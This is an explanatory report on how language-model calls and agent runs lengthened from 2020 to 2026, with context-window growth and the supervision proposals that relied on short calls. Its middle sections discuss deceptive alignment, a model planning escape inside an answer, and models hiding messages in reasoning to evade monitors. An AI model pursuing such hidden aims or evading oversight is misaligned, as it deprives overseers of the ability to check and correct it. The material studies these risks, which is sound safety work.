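# How single language-model calls grew longer, 2020 to 2026

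## What counts as one model call, and how is its length measured?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a likely next piece, appending it, and repeating until it reaches a stopping point. In a call, someone gives the model an instruction, perhaps with material to work on, and the model returns a result. In 2020 the instruction, material and result together came to about 1,500 words at most. By 2026 one call could take in a million tokens (the units in which models handle text), include long reasoning and hundreds of searches or commands, and last for hours.

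Longer calls matter for AI safety because several proposals for supervising capable AI systems rely on each call being short and narrow enough for someone to check separately. Whether this is still true depends partly on what counts as one call, and people who build these systems use "call" in at least two ways.

### A GPT-3 call in 2020

OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The string "ChatGPT is great!" splits into six tokens, three of them for "ChatGPT". A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives a window of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

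That window had to hold both the prompt (the input text) and the answer. A reply in *Idea of context for GPT 3 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which a 2,000-token prompt leaves 49 tokens, or about 37 words, for the answer. The example uses a limit of 2,049 tokens, one more than in the paper.

OpenAI (2020) described its first commercial interface to the model as "text in, text out", and an ordinary call was about as simple as that. To test grammar correction, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 one faulty sentence ("I eated the purple berries") with its correction, then asked it to correct five more. In one printed result, the model rewrote a sentence about renting a house cheap and dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. A reader comparing the two sentences can spot the change in seconds.

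Longer prompts were mostly longer lists of examples, and typically 10 to 100 examples would fit. GPT-3 could write news articles of about 500 words, which readers could tell from human-written ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Over long enough passages, its writing began to lose coherence.

Although individual calls were short, there were many of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 more than 300 applications used the model, and it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. A single answer couldn't be much more than 1,500 words long, so this implies at least roughly three million calls a day.

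### Requests, calls and runs

With GPT-3, a call was the same thing as a request, meaning one exchange with the server that runs the model. Chat programs already made this match less exact, because what feels to the user like one long exchange is a series of separate requests, each longer than the last. Dunn (2023), a Microsoft engineer, explains that the interfaces behind these programs are stateless. The model has only what the current request contains, so the chat program sends the entire conversation again with every new message.

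With agents, the two became completely separate. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model can only write text, so it needs a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands it writes and determines what input it receives next. Engineers often call this a "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

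If a user asks Codex for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, Codex sends the model a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model writes some reasoning and then a command to display the README. Codex runs the command, adds the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the end of the earlier prompt, and sends it all as a new request. One such action with its result is a tool step. The loop continues until the model writes a message without a command, and control then returns to the user. This can take hundreds of tool steps.

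The repetition adds up quickly. If the model takes one tool step per request, 300 steps need 301 requests, counting the one that yields the final answer. Write *b* for the length of the first prompt, *s* for the tokens that each step adds, and *n* for the number of steps. All the requests together then read

(*n* + 1)·*b* + *s*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues), a benchmark of very long tasks, reports average runs of over 200,000 tokens and over 400 tool steps in its heaviest setting, so a realistic value for *s* is around 500 tokens. With that value and a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, the last of the 301 requests is 160,000 tokens long, and all the requests together total about 25.6 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples that total.

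Prompt caching keeps this affordable. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server reuses its earlier computation for that part. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square. Vaughan (2026) says in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* that caching cuts input costs by up to 90%.

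Sources differ on whether this counts as one call or 301. OpenAI's developer guide uses "API call" for a single request. Bolin calls the request an "inference call" and the whole cycle a "turn." The wider unit is more useful for questions about oversight, because nobody has to look at the work between the first request and the last. Here, a call therefore means all the model's work from an instruction until control returns to whoever gave it. A run is all of an agent's work on one assignment, whether in one call or many. In Bolin's example, the user looks at the finished diagram and replies that the bike shed is missing. That reply starts a second call within the same run.

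The company that serves a model cannot always see calls in this sense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate requests on its public interface into sessions. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it also wrote the scaffold.

The definition is less clear when a long call outgrows the context window and the scaffold replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. The call continues because control has not returned to anyone. In an early version of Codex, the user had to request the summary, which ended one call and began another under the definition above. Codex now compacts automatically, so the same work counts as a single call.

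An agent may hand part of its job to a helper agent and wait for the report. The helper's work also runs from an instruction until control returns to whoever gave it, so it is a call within the parent's call. Whether to include the helper's tokens in the parent's total is a bookkeeping choice, which may well differ between two published figures.

A call ends when the model stops to ask the user a question, so a model that often asks will have shorter calls than one that guesses. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for permission are harder to classify. By default, Claude Code requires the user's approval for each action, and it is hard to say whether users take back control each time they approve one. The call arguably continues because the user gives no new instruction, but the user is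 still supervising the work.

### Five measures of length

*Tokens read* can mean the size of the largest single request, which the context window limits, or the total across all requests, which has no such limit. In the worked example, the largest request is 160,000 tokens and the total is 25.6 million. The total mostly reflects how often the scaffold resent the same text, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean that the model had much text in its context at any one time.

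*Tokens written* come closer to what the model did, since they cover its reasoning, commands and answer, but they leave out its input. They also make a wordy model look busier than a terse one, and a ten-token command can start a job that occupies a machine all day. Counting *tool steps* has a similar weakness, because listing the files in a folder and training a neural network can each count as one step. *Long-running agents*, from the documentation of Cloudflare, which hosts such programs, gives the wait for a tool's result as anything from seconds to hours.

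Users notice *clock time*. In Anthropic's data, the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the model starts working until it stops, lasted around 45 seconds. Only the extreme tail was long, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then falling somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner (one fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version), and helpers working in parallel shorten the time further while the amount of work stays the same or grows. Waiting lengthens clock time, because an hour an agent spends idle until a test finishes is counted too.

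The last measure is *the time a human would need for the same task*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic cites a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, at a time when even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures don't conflict, because METR's measures how long the task would take a person, and a model might finish it in a fraction of that time. Human time is the only one of these measures that does not change with the model's speed or the scaffold's design, but it doesn't show what the model did, including whether a five-hour task took one call or fifty.

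The word "horizon" can be confusing here because researchers who train agents also use it for the length of the record an agent leaves. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on records that average 45,000 tokens and describe this as scaling the agent's horizon. That average does not measure how long a person would take to do the same tasks.

### The Horizon experiment

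An experiment from autumn 2026 shows how far the measures can diverge. *Horizon Labs Report*, by Wuhrmann, Schmotz and colleagues, describes how a group in Tübingen gave an agent named Horizon a blank account on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, along with computing power and the goal of getting real users to adopt what it published. Horizon ran on Claude Opus 5.5 inside Claude Code. It released 38 models, mostly small ones for narrow jobs such as restoring punctuation or detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, and people downloaded them more than 50,000 times.

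The totals below for the run's working time, fresh tokens and words are calculated from figures given by Wuhrmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Horizon's run |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 weeks |
| Time at work | about 16 minutes a day on average, or 13 hours in all |
| Tokens processed | 1.9 billion |
| Tokens processed, without those re-read from cache | about 76 million |
| Tokens written | 3.1 million (about 2.3 million words) |
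| Computing jobs it started | over 600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) |

The researchers describe the agent, Horizon, as "running 24/7", but although it was always available, it worked for only about 1% of the time. Cloudflare says of long-running agents generally that each "exists continuously but runs intermittently", and gives the example of an agent that is dormant 99% of the time. Horizon started running at around 10:00 UTC, when Hugging Face refreshed its download counts, checked which models people wanted, and improved the ones that seemed worth the effort. It did next to nothing on most days, and its average of 16 minutes a day comes from a few busy ones.

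The 1.9 billion tokens, by contrast, overstate the run's length. Horizon processed about 600 tokens for each one it wrote, and 96% of the tokens it processed were text the server had already handled. Because of that repetition, the run would have cost only about $1,030 at list prices.

The number of tokens written is probably the most relevant figure for anyone who wants to check the work. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 155 hours to read what the agent wrote in 13 hours. That excludes the tool results, without which much of the text would make little sense. Wuhrmann and colleagues had two other language models check every tool call for signs of cheating.

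Human time is the hardest entry to fill in. One person working alone would presumably have needed months to build, test and document 38 models, but that is a guess. A real figure would require timing people as they do the work.

The number of calls also depends on how a call is defined. If each waking starts a new call, the run consisted of several dozen calls, most of them very short. If a call ends only when a person intervenes, the last three weeks or so were a single call. The researchers answered 13 requests for help and sent 7 messages of their own, most of them in the first three days and none after October 22.

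## Why did some safety proposals rely on short calls?

People can usually judge a system's work by checking it or by waiting for the results. Neither helps much when the work is beyond their understanding and the results take decades to arrive, as with a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. In the 2010s, some AI safety researchers proposed getting around this by building capable systems from many small pieces of thinking, each simple enough for a person to judge. Once language models could do some of these pieces, a short call was the natural way to do each one.

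### Large problems from small pieces

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked out much of this idea under the name "amplification". Ought, a research lab that named Christiano as a board member in 2018, also worked on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to work on a problem and 100 assistants, each exactly as capable and motivated as that person. The assistants also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers come back at once. In the iterated version, every assistant has 100 assistants too, and so on.

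The total thinking time grows quickly with each layer of assistants, even though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. With one layer, 101 people work for a total of about 25 hours. A second layer raises the total to about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, and a third raises it to over 250,000 hours. These totals are upper limits because they assume that people consult all 100 of their assistants, which would leave them nine seconds for each, including the time to phrase the question and read the reply.

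Christiano called the limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. The definition is deliberately circular and puzzled some readers. If every copy asks the next one the same question, no copy ever answers it. HCH works only if the copies pass on smaller questions than they received, until some are small enough to answer directly.

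Nobody can build HCH itself, but Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes finite versions. Write *H* for one short piece of work and *x* for the problem. Iteration puts several such pieces in a chain, here with three:

*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init")))

When calls are nested, the innermost runs first. Each call receives the problem, the number of calls remaining and the latest partial answer. It can also leave notes for the next call, as long as that call has time to read them. In recursion, a call can send questions to further calls, which can do the same, up to an overall limit. The recursive scheme without that limit is called HCH.

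Christiano also wanted to use such systems for training. A model gives better answers when it can reason step by step and split a problem among copies of itself. Developers can train a new model to give those better answers directly, a step called distillation, and then let copies of the new model help each other in the next round. Work that took a whole tree of calls in one round fits into a single call in the next, so even a short distilled call may do a great deal of work that nobody can see.

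Ought used the term factored cognition for breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". By 2022 language models could do some of those tasks, and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun restated the case for this approach in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought defines a process-based system as one that works through steps people can understand and supervise directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system end to end and supervise only the final result.

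Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of process. They understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, so they didn't need a record of similar telescopes succeeding. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of the opposite is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. One of its components looks like a model of the game, but training shaped all the components together to win, so this one may not represent the game in a way a person could follow. Ought places Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of bounded services between the two, because each service has a clearly defined role but developers still train it on outcomes.

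### One question, call by call

Stuhlmüller and Byun use the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question and searches for studies. It then checks whether each study's participants resemble the user, whether the study is a randomised trial (or an analysis of several), and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. They admit this is far from a great process.

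Ought says it built its research assistant, Elicit, along these lines, using many language-model calls to produce one literature review. A question such as whether a trial was biased breaks down into smaller ones, until a single call only has to check whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. The table follows the iron question through such a system, with illustrative details.

| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
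|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | "Should I take iron?" and a few facts about the user | "Do iron tablets reduce tiredness in women of about 30 without anaemia?" |
| Suggest search terms | The clarified question | A list of terms |
| Compare participants | The clarified question and one study's description of its participants | Similar or not, with the sentence that decides it |
| Look for a placebo | One paragraph of one study | A confidence level and the relevant phrase |
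| Judge the risk of bias | The answers about placebos and blinding for one study | Acceptable or not, with a reason |
| Write the summary | The clarified question and the findings of the studies that passed | An answer for the user |

An ordinary program runs the search, passes answers between calls and drops the studies that failed. The call that looks for a placebo doesn't receive the user's question, and the call that writes the summary doesn't receive the rejected studies.

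With 40 studies of 60 paragraphs each, the search for placebos alone takes 2,400 calls, one per paragraph. Nobody would read them all, since that would amount to reading the studies, but a supervisor can check any one of them in under a minute. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the supervisor can trace the error to the call that made it.

A call that has only a small part of a text can miss errors that depend on the rest. Suppose a paragraph states that both groups took identical capsules, and only another page shows whether one group's capsules lacked iron. A call that has just the paragraph can't be used to check the claim. Ought tried something similar with people, using short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. By picking out implausible steps, the participants together could distinguish some of the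 invalid arguments from the valid ones. This is somewhat encouraging, but a safety case would need a method that catches far more of the errors.

### The five conditions

These texts describe small tasks, limited memory and local roles, mostly as one package. This report draws five separate conditions from them, listed below, because longer calls may break some but not others. Together the conditions form the short-call premise, the assumption that calls are short and narrow enough for someone to check individually and cannot carry a plan of their own.

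A call is *readable* if a person can read all of its input and output within minutes. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that this makes direct supervision possible, because people can demonstrate a short task and give feedback on it. Christiano adds that people can more easily tell what the whole system is doing and can intervene at more points. Short tasks also made training data cheaper to collect. If training takes a billion examples, recording people thinking for ten minutes per example costs much less than recording them for 1,000 days.

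A *narrow* call gets one sub-question and only the material it needs. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that recording how people solve problems in narrow contexts gives accurate signals for training models to do the same. Narrowness should also make scheming harder. A model given one paragraph about capsules isn't told who is asking or what will happen to its answer, so it has very little information to plan with.

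A call is *stateless* if the model sees its earlier writing only when the scaffold passes it on. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit "uninterpretable intermediate state", meaning anything a system carries between steps in a form that people can't read. Notes between calls are allowed because a supervisor can read them too. With stateless calls, the model would have to put any plan that spans many calls in the notes or come up with it again each time.

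A call is *shallow* if little step-by-step computation fits into it. Here Stuhlmüller and Byun worry about inner misalignment, in which a model ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. They think this is most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow, and less likely when its computation and memory are limited. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, argued for a similar limit on each model, which he called "boundedness".

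Finally, a call is *judged by its own step* if training rewards the quality of that one answer and ignores what happens later. Stuhlmüller and Byun want developers to optimise each component for its local role. Christiano describes a form of reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a high score) in which an overseer scores each proposed action before anyone carries it out. The model can't raise its score by tampering with the consequences, because they don't affect it. For example, undetected fraud will raise a business adviser's score if developers reward it for profits a year later, but adds nothing if they reward it for advice that a careful supervisor approves in advance.

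A GPT-3 call in 2020 met all five conditions almost by default. It was short and self-contained, and developers had trained the model to predict human text without regard to later outcomes.

But the conditions don't have to go together. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, separates Stuhlmüller and Byun's version, which centres on limiting hidden computation, from one by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. In Karnofsky's version, an AI system may brainstorm for five hours, unseen by anyone, and then propose to send an email. This still counts as process-based supervision if the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours, and if training never rewards it for what the email achieves. Such a call is judged by its own step, even though it is neither readable nor shallow. The idea has since been named MONA, for "myopic optimization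 with non-myopic approval".

### Are short calls safer?

People debating short calls tend to conflate the claim that such calls are safer with the claim that developers would keep building systems from them, though someone can easily accept the first and doubt the second.

Christiano made the best-known recent case for safety in 2023, while arguing that researchers should share more of what they know about language-model agents. His example was AutoGPT, an early scaffold that had a model prompt itself in a loop. Such an agent pursues a goal by taking steps that a person would rate highly, so the model's estimate of what people would approve of affects every step. Developers don't have to turn the goal into a number that the system could learn to game. If breaking tasks into smaller parts makes agents more useful, developers can also reach a given level of ability with weaker models. He thought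 this would make deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only to serve some hidden aim) significantly less likely, because he believed the risk grows with the complexity of what developers optimise end to end.

He guessed that progress on agents was positive on balance, but he called himself ambivalent and would have strongly discouraged anyone from trying to improve safety by speeding it up.

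Some experimental evidence suggests that splitting up a question makes a model's reasoning easier to trust. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* presents two papers. One found that splitting up a question made the model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how it reached its answer. The other found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks it covered. Splitting up questions may therefore help most with the kind of reasoning that gets harder to trust as models improve, though these results are about question answering and provide little evidence about agents with plans.

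*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* raises the deeper objection that a system may do reasoning that doesn't appear in the text it prints. A model could work out how to escape supervision while preparing its answer, and the answer could then be the first step of the escape. Judging each step separately removes the reward for long-range scheming, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has no long-range aims. To predict what an auditor will approve, the model has to form expectations about the future, and in doing so it could develop preferences about the future.

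According to the essay, this worry goes away if each step contains only a small amount of hidden processing, but such a system is unlikely to get much useful work done. If that is right, keeping the calls shallow makes them safe but also limits what they can do.

The philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful about what systems with short horizons can do. His 2023 report *Scheming AIs* concludes that much of the work needed for safety does not require AI systems with long-term goals. Systems without such goals could write research papers with fairly short periods of supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code or attack a system to test its security.

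Carlsmith illustrates the harder cases with a person who wants to make a billion dollars within about a year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. An AI system proposes one next step at a time and cares only about the reward the person gives for that proposal. He suggests thinking of it as a succession of agents that each care only about the very near future. If the person can recognise a good step, even without being able to think of one, the system's best strategy is to keep proposing steps that really lead towards the billion. If the person is a poor judge, the likely failure is a plan that looks good and doesn't work, which is much less alarming than a plan designed to take over.

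In this argument, "short" describes what the system cares about, so the system could still think for hours before each proposal. Carlsmith, like Karnofsky, defends the last of the five conditions, and someone could accept his argument without insisting on small calls.

He lists several reasons his readers might remain pessimistic. The necessary tasks may be so hard that people can't check the steps. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could also easily convert a powerful short-term system into a long-term one, a worry he shares. Finally, systems trained directly for long-term goals may work better and so outcompete short-term ones.

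In 2024, a commenter disputed a post which argued that reaching general AI through reinforcement learning was bad news for safety. According to the post, a plain language model has no reason to lie strategically because nobody trained it to plan ahead, whereas a model rewarded for final results may write reasoning that no longer shows how it reached them. The commenter replied that written reasoning gets more ability out of the same underlying model, so less of the work is hidden. For a given level of ability, the commenter therefore preferred a weaker text generator with more reasoning to a stronger generator alone.

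The commenter agreed that reinforcement learning probably makes any particular model riskier, and named Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than the plain Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the commenter preferred to compare systems of equal ability, assuming that developers would reach that ability one way or another. The post's author rejected that assumption and wanted society to stay below human-level AI for now. They also disagreed about whether a model under strong pressure could hide messages in its reasoning. The commenter thought that periodically rewording the text would largely prevent this, while the author expected models to find ways around it.

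### Would developers keep using them?

Stuhlmüller and Byun were worried about this in 2022. They describe outcome-based training as an attractor, a state that systems tend to fall into. A team starts by dividing the work sensibly among a system's parts, then measures the overall result and finds that training all the parts together almost always improves it. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. Vision and language research had both moved this way, from structured systems to end-to-end ones that performed far better.

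Proponents of process-based systems hoped that these could be an attractor too, meaning that systems built this way would tend to stay that way. If one part of a system proposed a change that raised performance but blurred the components' roles, another part, assigned to look for errors, might reject it. The proponents acknowledged that this would hold only within individual systems, and only if components with clear roles were fairly easy to tell from those without, whereas the pull towards outcomes doesn't depend on either condition.

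Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano's 2023 post on this point. He thought decomposition helped current models with almost no tasks, and said that AutoGPT "does not actually work". He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments that taught long-term planning. These would still be language-model agents, but he saw no reason to expect them to keep working in steps that people could follow. He considered such training among the worst ways to build AI if one wants to be able to align it. He described his disagreement with Christiano as mainly about where the field was heading.

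Christiano replied that he expected the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its step-by-step reasoning and its work with tools to keep widening. He gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context, where each part sees only its own piece, would clearly improve performance by about as much as step-by-step reasoning had. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that performed worse when its makers removed parts of the scaffold. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get similar results mostly through reinforcement learning, with much less scaffolding.

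As Christiano expected, agents in 2026 depend on written reasoning and tools. But developers now train them by reinforcement learning over whole runs, and this has made more than a marginal difference.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* gives a reason to expect that pull to grow stronger. A system trained purely on the next step has no stake in the project. The essay compares it to an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before it is sent and that the boss will then judge the email on its own merits. Even a lazy or selfish employee expects to deal with the reply. An auditor who looks at one step also can't easily judge an action that makes sense only in light of all the earlier steps without redoing much of the project. The essay therefore expects the loss of ability to be "super high" for the most capable systems, though it allows that the loss might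 have been zero or even negative for the models of 2023.

OpenAI trained models to score solutions to maths problems, and the one trained on feedback about each step was much more reliable than the one trained on final answers. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI suggested that this early result could lead to a method that was both more capable and better aligned, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether it would extend beyond mathematics. Even if it had, developers could have adopted the method without keeping calls short, since feedback on each step works just as well when the model writes the whole solution in one call.

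Christiano also took commercial pressure seriously. When another commenter asked why developers shouldn't rely on step-by-step reasoning and decomposition alone, he replied that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time, but that this was wildly uncompetitive. As a compromise, he proposed distilling the results back into the model, with an overseer's judgement of each step as the reward. He thought this might cut the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by about 30% compared with having the new model merely imitate the results. Carlsmith expected that people might well train AI systems with long-term goals even if the safety work didn't need them.

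Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed developing process-based systems in advance. They thought that serious trouble with early advanced systems would make the advantages of supervising process obvious, and that people would then probably switch for the most important uses if someone already knew how to build process-based systems that were good enough.

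## How did context windows grow from 2,048 tokens to a million?

In 2020, the context window made part of the short-call premise unavoidable. Anyone with a question about a text too long for GPT-3's window had to split the text first. Developers have since raised that limit about 500-fold, mostly within a single year.

### From GPT-3 to Gemini 4 Neon

The research organisation Epoch AI lists two versions of GPT-4 in June 2023, with windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A month later Anthropic's Claude 2 had 100,000, and by November Claude 2.1 had 200,000. Google made the largest jump. Its Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720 tokens and the successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepted 1,048,576, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who keeps dated notes on such releases. Willison also quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents. Johnson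 said the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window when they started in 2022, and 1.5 million in late 2024.

After that, most windows stopped growing and a few shrank. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro accepted two million tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the next month, accepted one million. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted over a million tokens in April 2025, but GPT-5.2, a flagship model released eight months later, accepted 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Meta, by contrast, advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout.

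By late 2026 the usual context window was about a million tokens, even for small models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four Claude models the company offered in October, including Haiku 5.5, which is meant for routine, high-volume work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) quotes Meta giving the same figure for Muse Ember, its smallest model. Google DeepMind's July model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), also gives it, as does the Gemini 4 Neon card, according to the summary in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies 1,050,000 tokens for that model, which OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

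Developers also limit how much a model can write in one request. *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*, a developer's copy of Microsoft's tables, lists limits for GPT-4 Turbo of 128,000 input tokens, enough for a novel, and 4,096 output tokens, or about 3,000 words.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | shares the window | Brown and colleagues |
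| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,000 or 32,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, early access | 1,048,576 | 8,192 | Willison |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 4,096 | *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)* |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | – | Willison |
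| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | 32,768 | Willison |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 128,000 | eWeek |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | TecAdmin |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | 1,000,000 | – | ETV Bharat |
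| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | 64,000, or up to 1,000,000 in the background | NDTV Profit |

The windows in the table are not all strictly comparable. Willison's figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 count only input, while GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens combine 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. The output limit also covers the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This is probably why output limits rose sharply once models began to reason at length. In September 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini could write 65,536 tokens, four times as many as GPT-4o.

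### Why a longer window costs more

GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, networks in which each token draws on the tokens before it through an operation called attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of each token up to and including *i*, which gives a score for how much that token matters here. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

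output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, where *wᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σ*ₘ* exp(*qᵢ*·*kₘ*/√*d*)

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each list, and *j* and *m* run over the tokens up to *i*. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each runs 96 copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel.

In a text of *n* tokens, each attention head has about *n*²/2 pairs of tokens to compare. That is 2.1 million pairs at 2,048 tokens and 500 billion at a million, about 240,000 times as many.

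The total work grows much less than this, because a transformer also does a lot of computation on each token separately, and that part grows only in proportion to length. By a rough calculation from GPT-3's published dimensions, comparing tokens, the part that grows with the square of length, makes up a little over 1% of the work at 2,048 tokens and almost 90% at a million. The total rises about 3,700-fold for a text about 490 times as long.

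Memory is the other big cost. A token's keys and values stay the same once the network has computed them, so the server stores them for use with every later token. The space they need per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. In GPT-3's design, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, this comes to 2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4.7 MB for a token of roughly four letters. A full window of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 GB. A million tokens would take 4.7 TB, more than 13 times as much as the model itself and enough to fill 59 AI chips with 80 GB each, all for one user's request.

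GPT-3 also had a simpler limit on its context window. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network needs a signal for each token's position. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each of its 2,048 positions, so it had no signal for a 2,049th token.

### How developers got around the costs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how their largest models handle a million tokens. The methods below come mostly from research papers and open models with published designs.

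The obvious way to compute attention is to write out the whole table of scores, which at a million tokens would take 2 TB of memory for a single head. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which avoids this by working through the text in blocks. The chip loads one block of keys and values into its small, fast memory and computes the scores for that block. For each query it keeps only the highest score so far, the running sum of the exponentials and the running weighted total of the values. When a later block has a higher score, the chip rescales both totals. The result is the same apart from rounding, but the memory for this step now grows in proportion to length. FlashAttention makes the same number of comparisons but runs faster, because chips had been spending much of their time moving scores in and out of slow memory.

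Model designers shrank the stored keys and values in a different way, by letting attention heads share them. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed that all the heads in a layer share a single set, and researchers at Google later proposed a compromise where small groups of heads share one. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Across its 80 layers, it stores about 0.33 MB per token instead of the 2.6 MB it would need without sharing.

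| Tokens in the window | Keys and values in GPT-3's design | Keys and values in Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 9.7 GB | 0.67 GB |
| 128,000 | 604 GB | 42 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 TB | 328 GB |

Even with sharing, a small model needs a lot of memory to process a million tokens. Willison cites memory requirements from Alibaba's Qwen team for two open models that accept a million tokens. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, needs at least 120 GB at full length, although its weights take up only about 15 GB. Long prompts also take time to read. On a powerful Apple desktop computer, a compressed version of that model took 350 seconds to process 120,000 tokens before it wrote its first word.

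To represent word order, most developers replaced GPT-3's learned positions with rotary encodings. These rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. A rotary model can in principle handle any position, but in practice it fails on distances much longer than those in its training. Researchers at Meta fixed this in 2023 by shrinking the positions. To extend a model from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, they divided every position by 16, so that token 32,000 got the angle that token 2,000 used to have. The model then needed only a short period of extra training to adapt to the finer spacing. Later models often slow the rotation from the start instead. Qwen's million-token models use a third method, Dual Chunk Attention, which splits the text into chunks and renumbers the distances between tokens so that none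 exceeds the longest distance in training.

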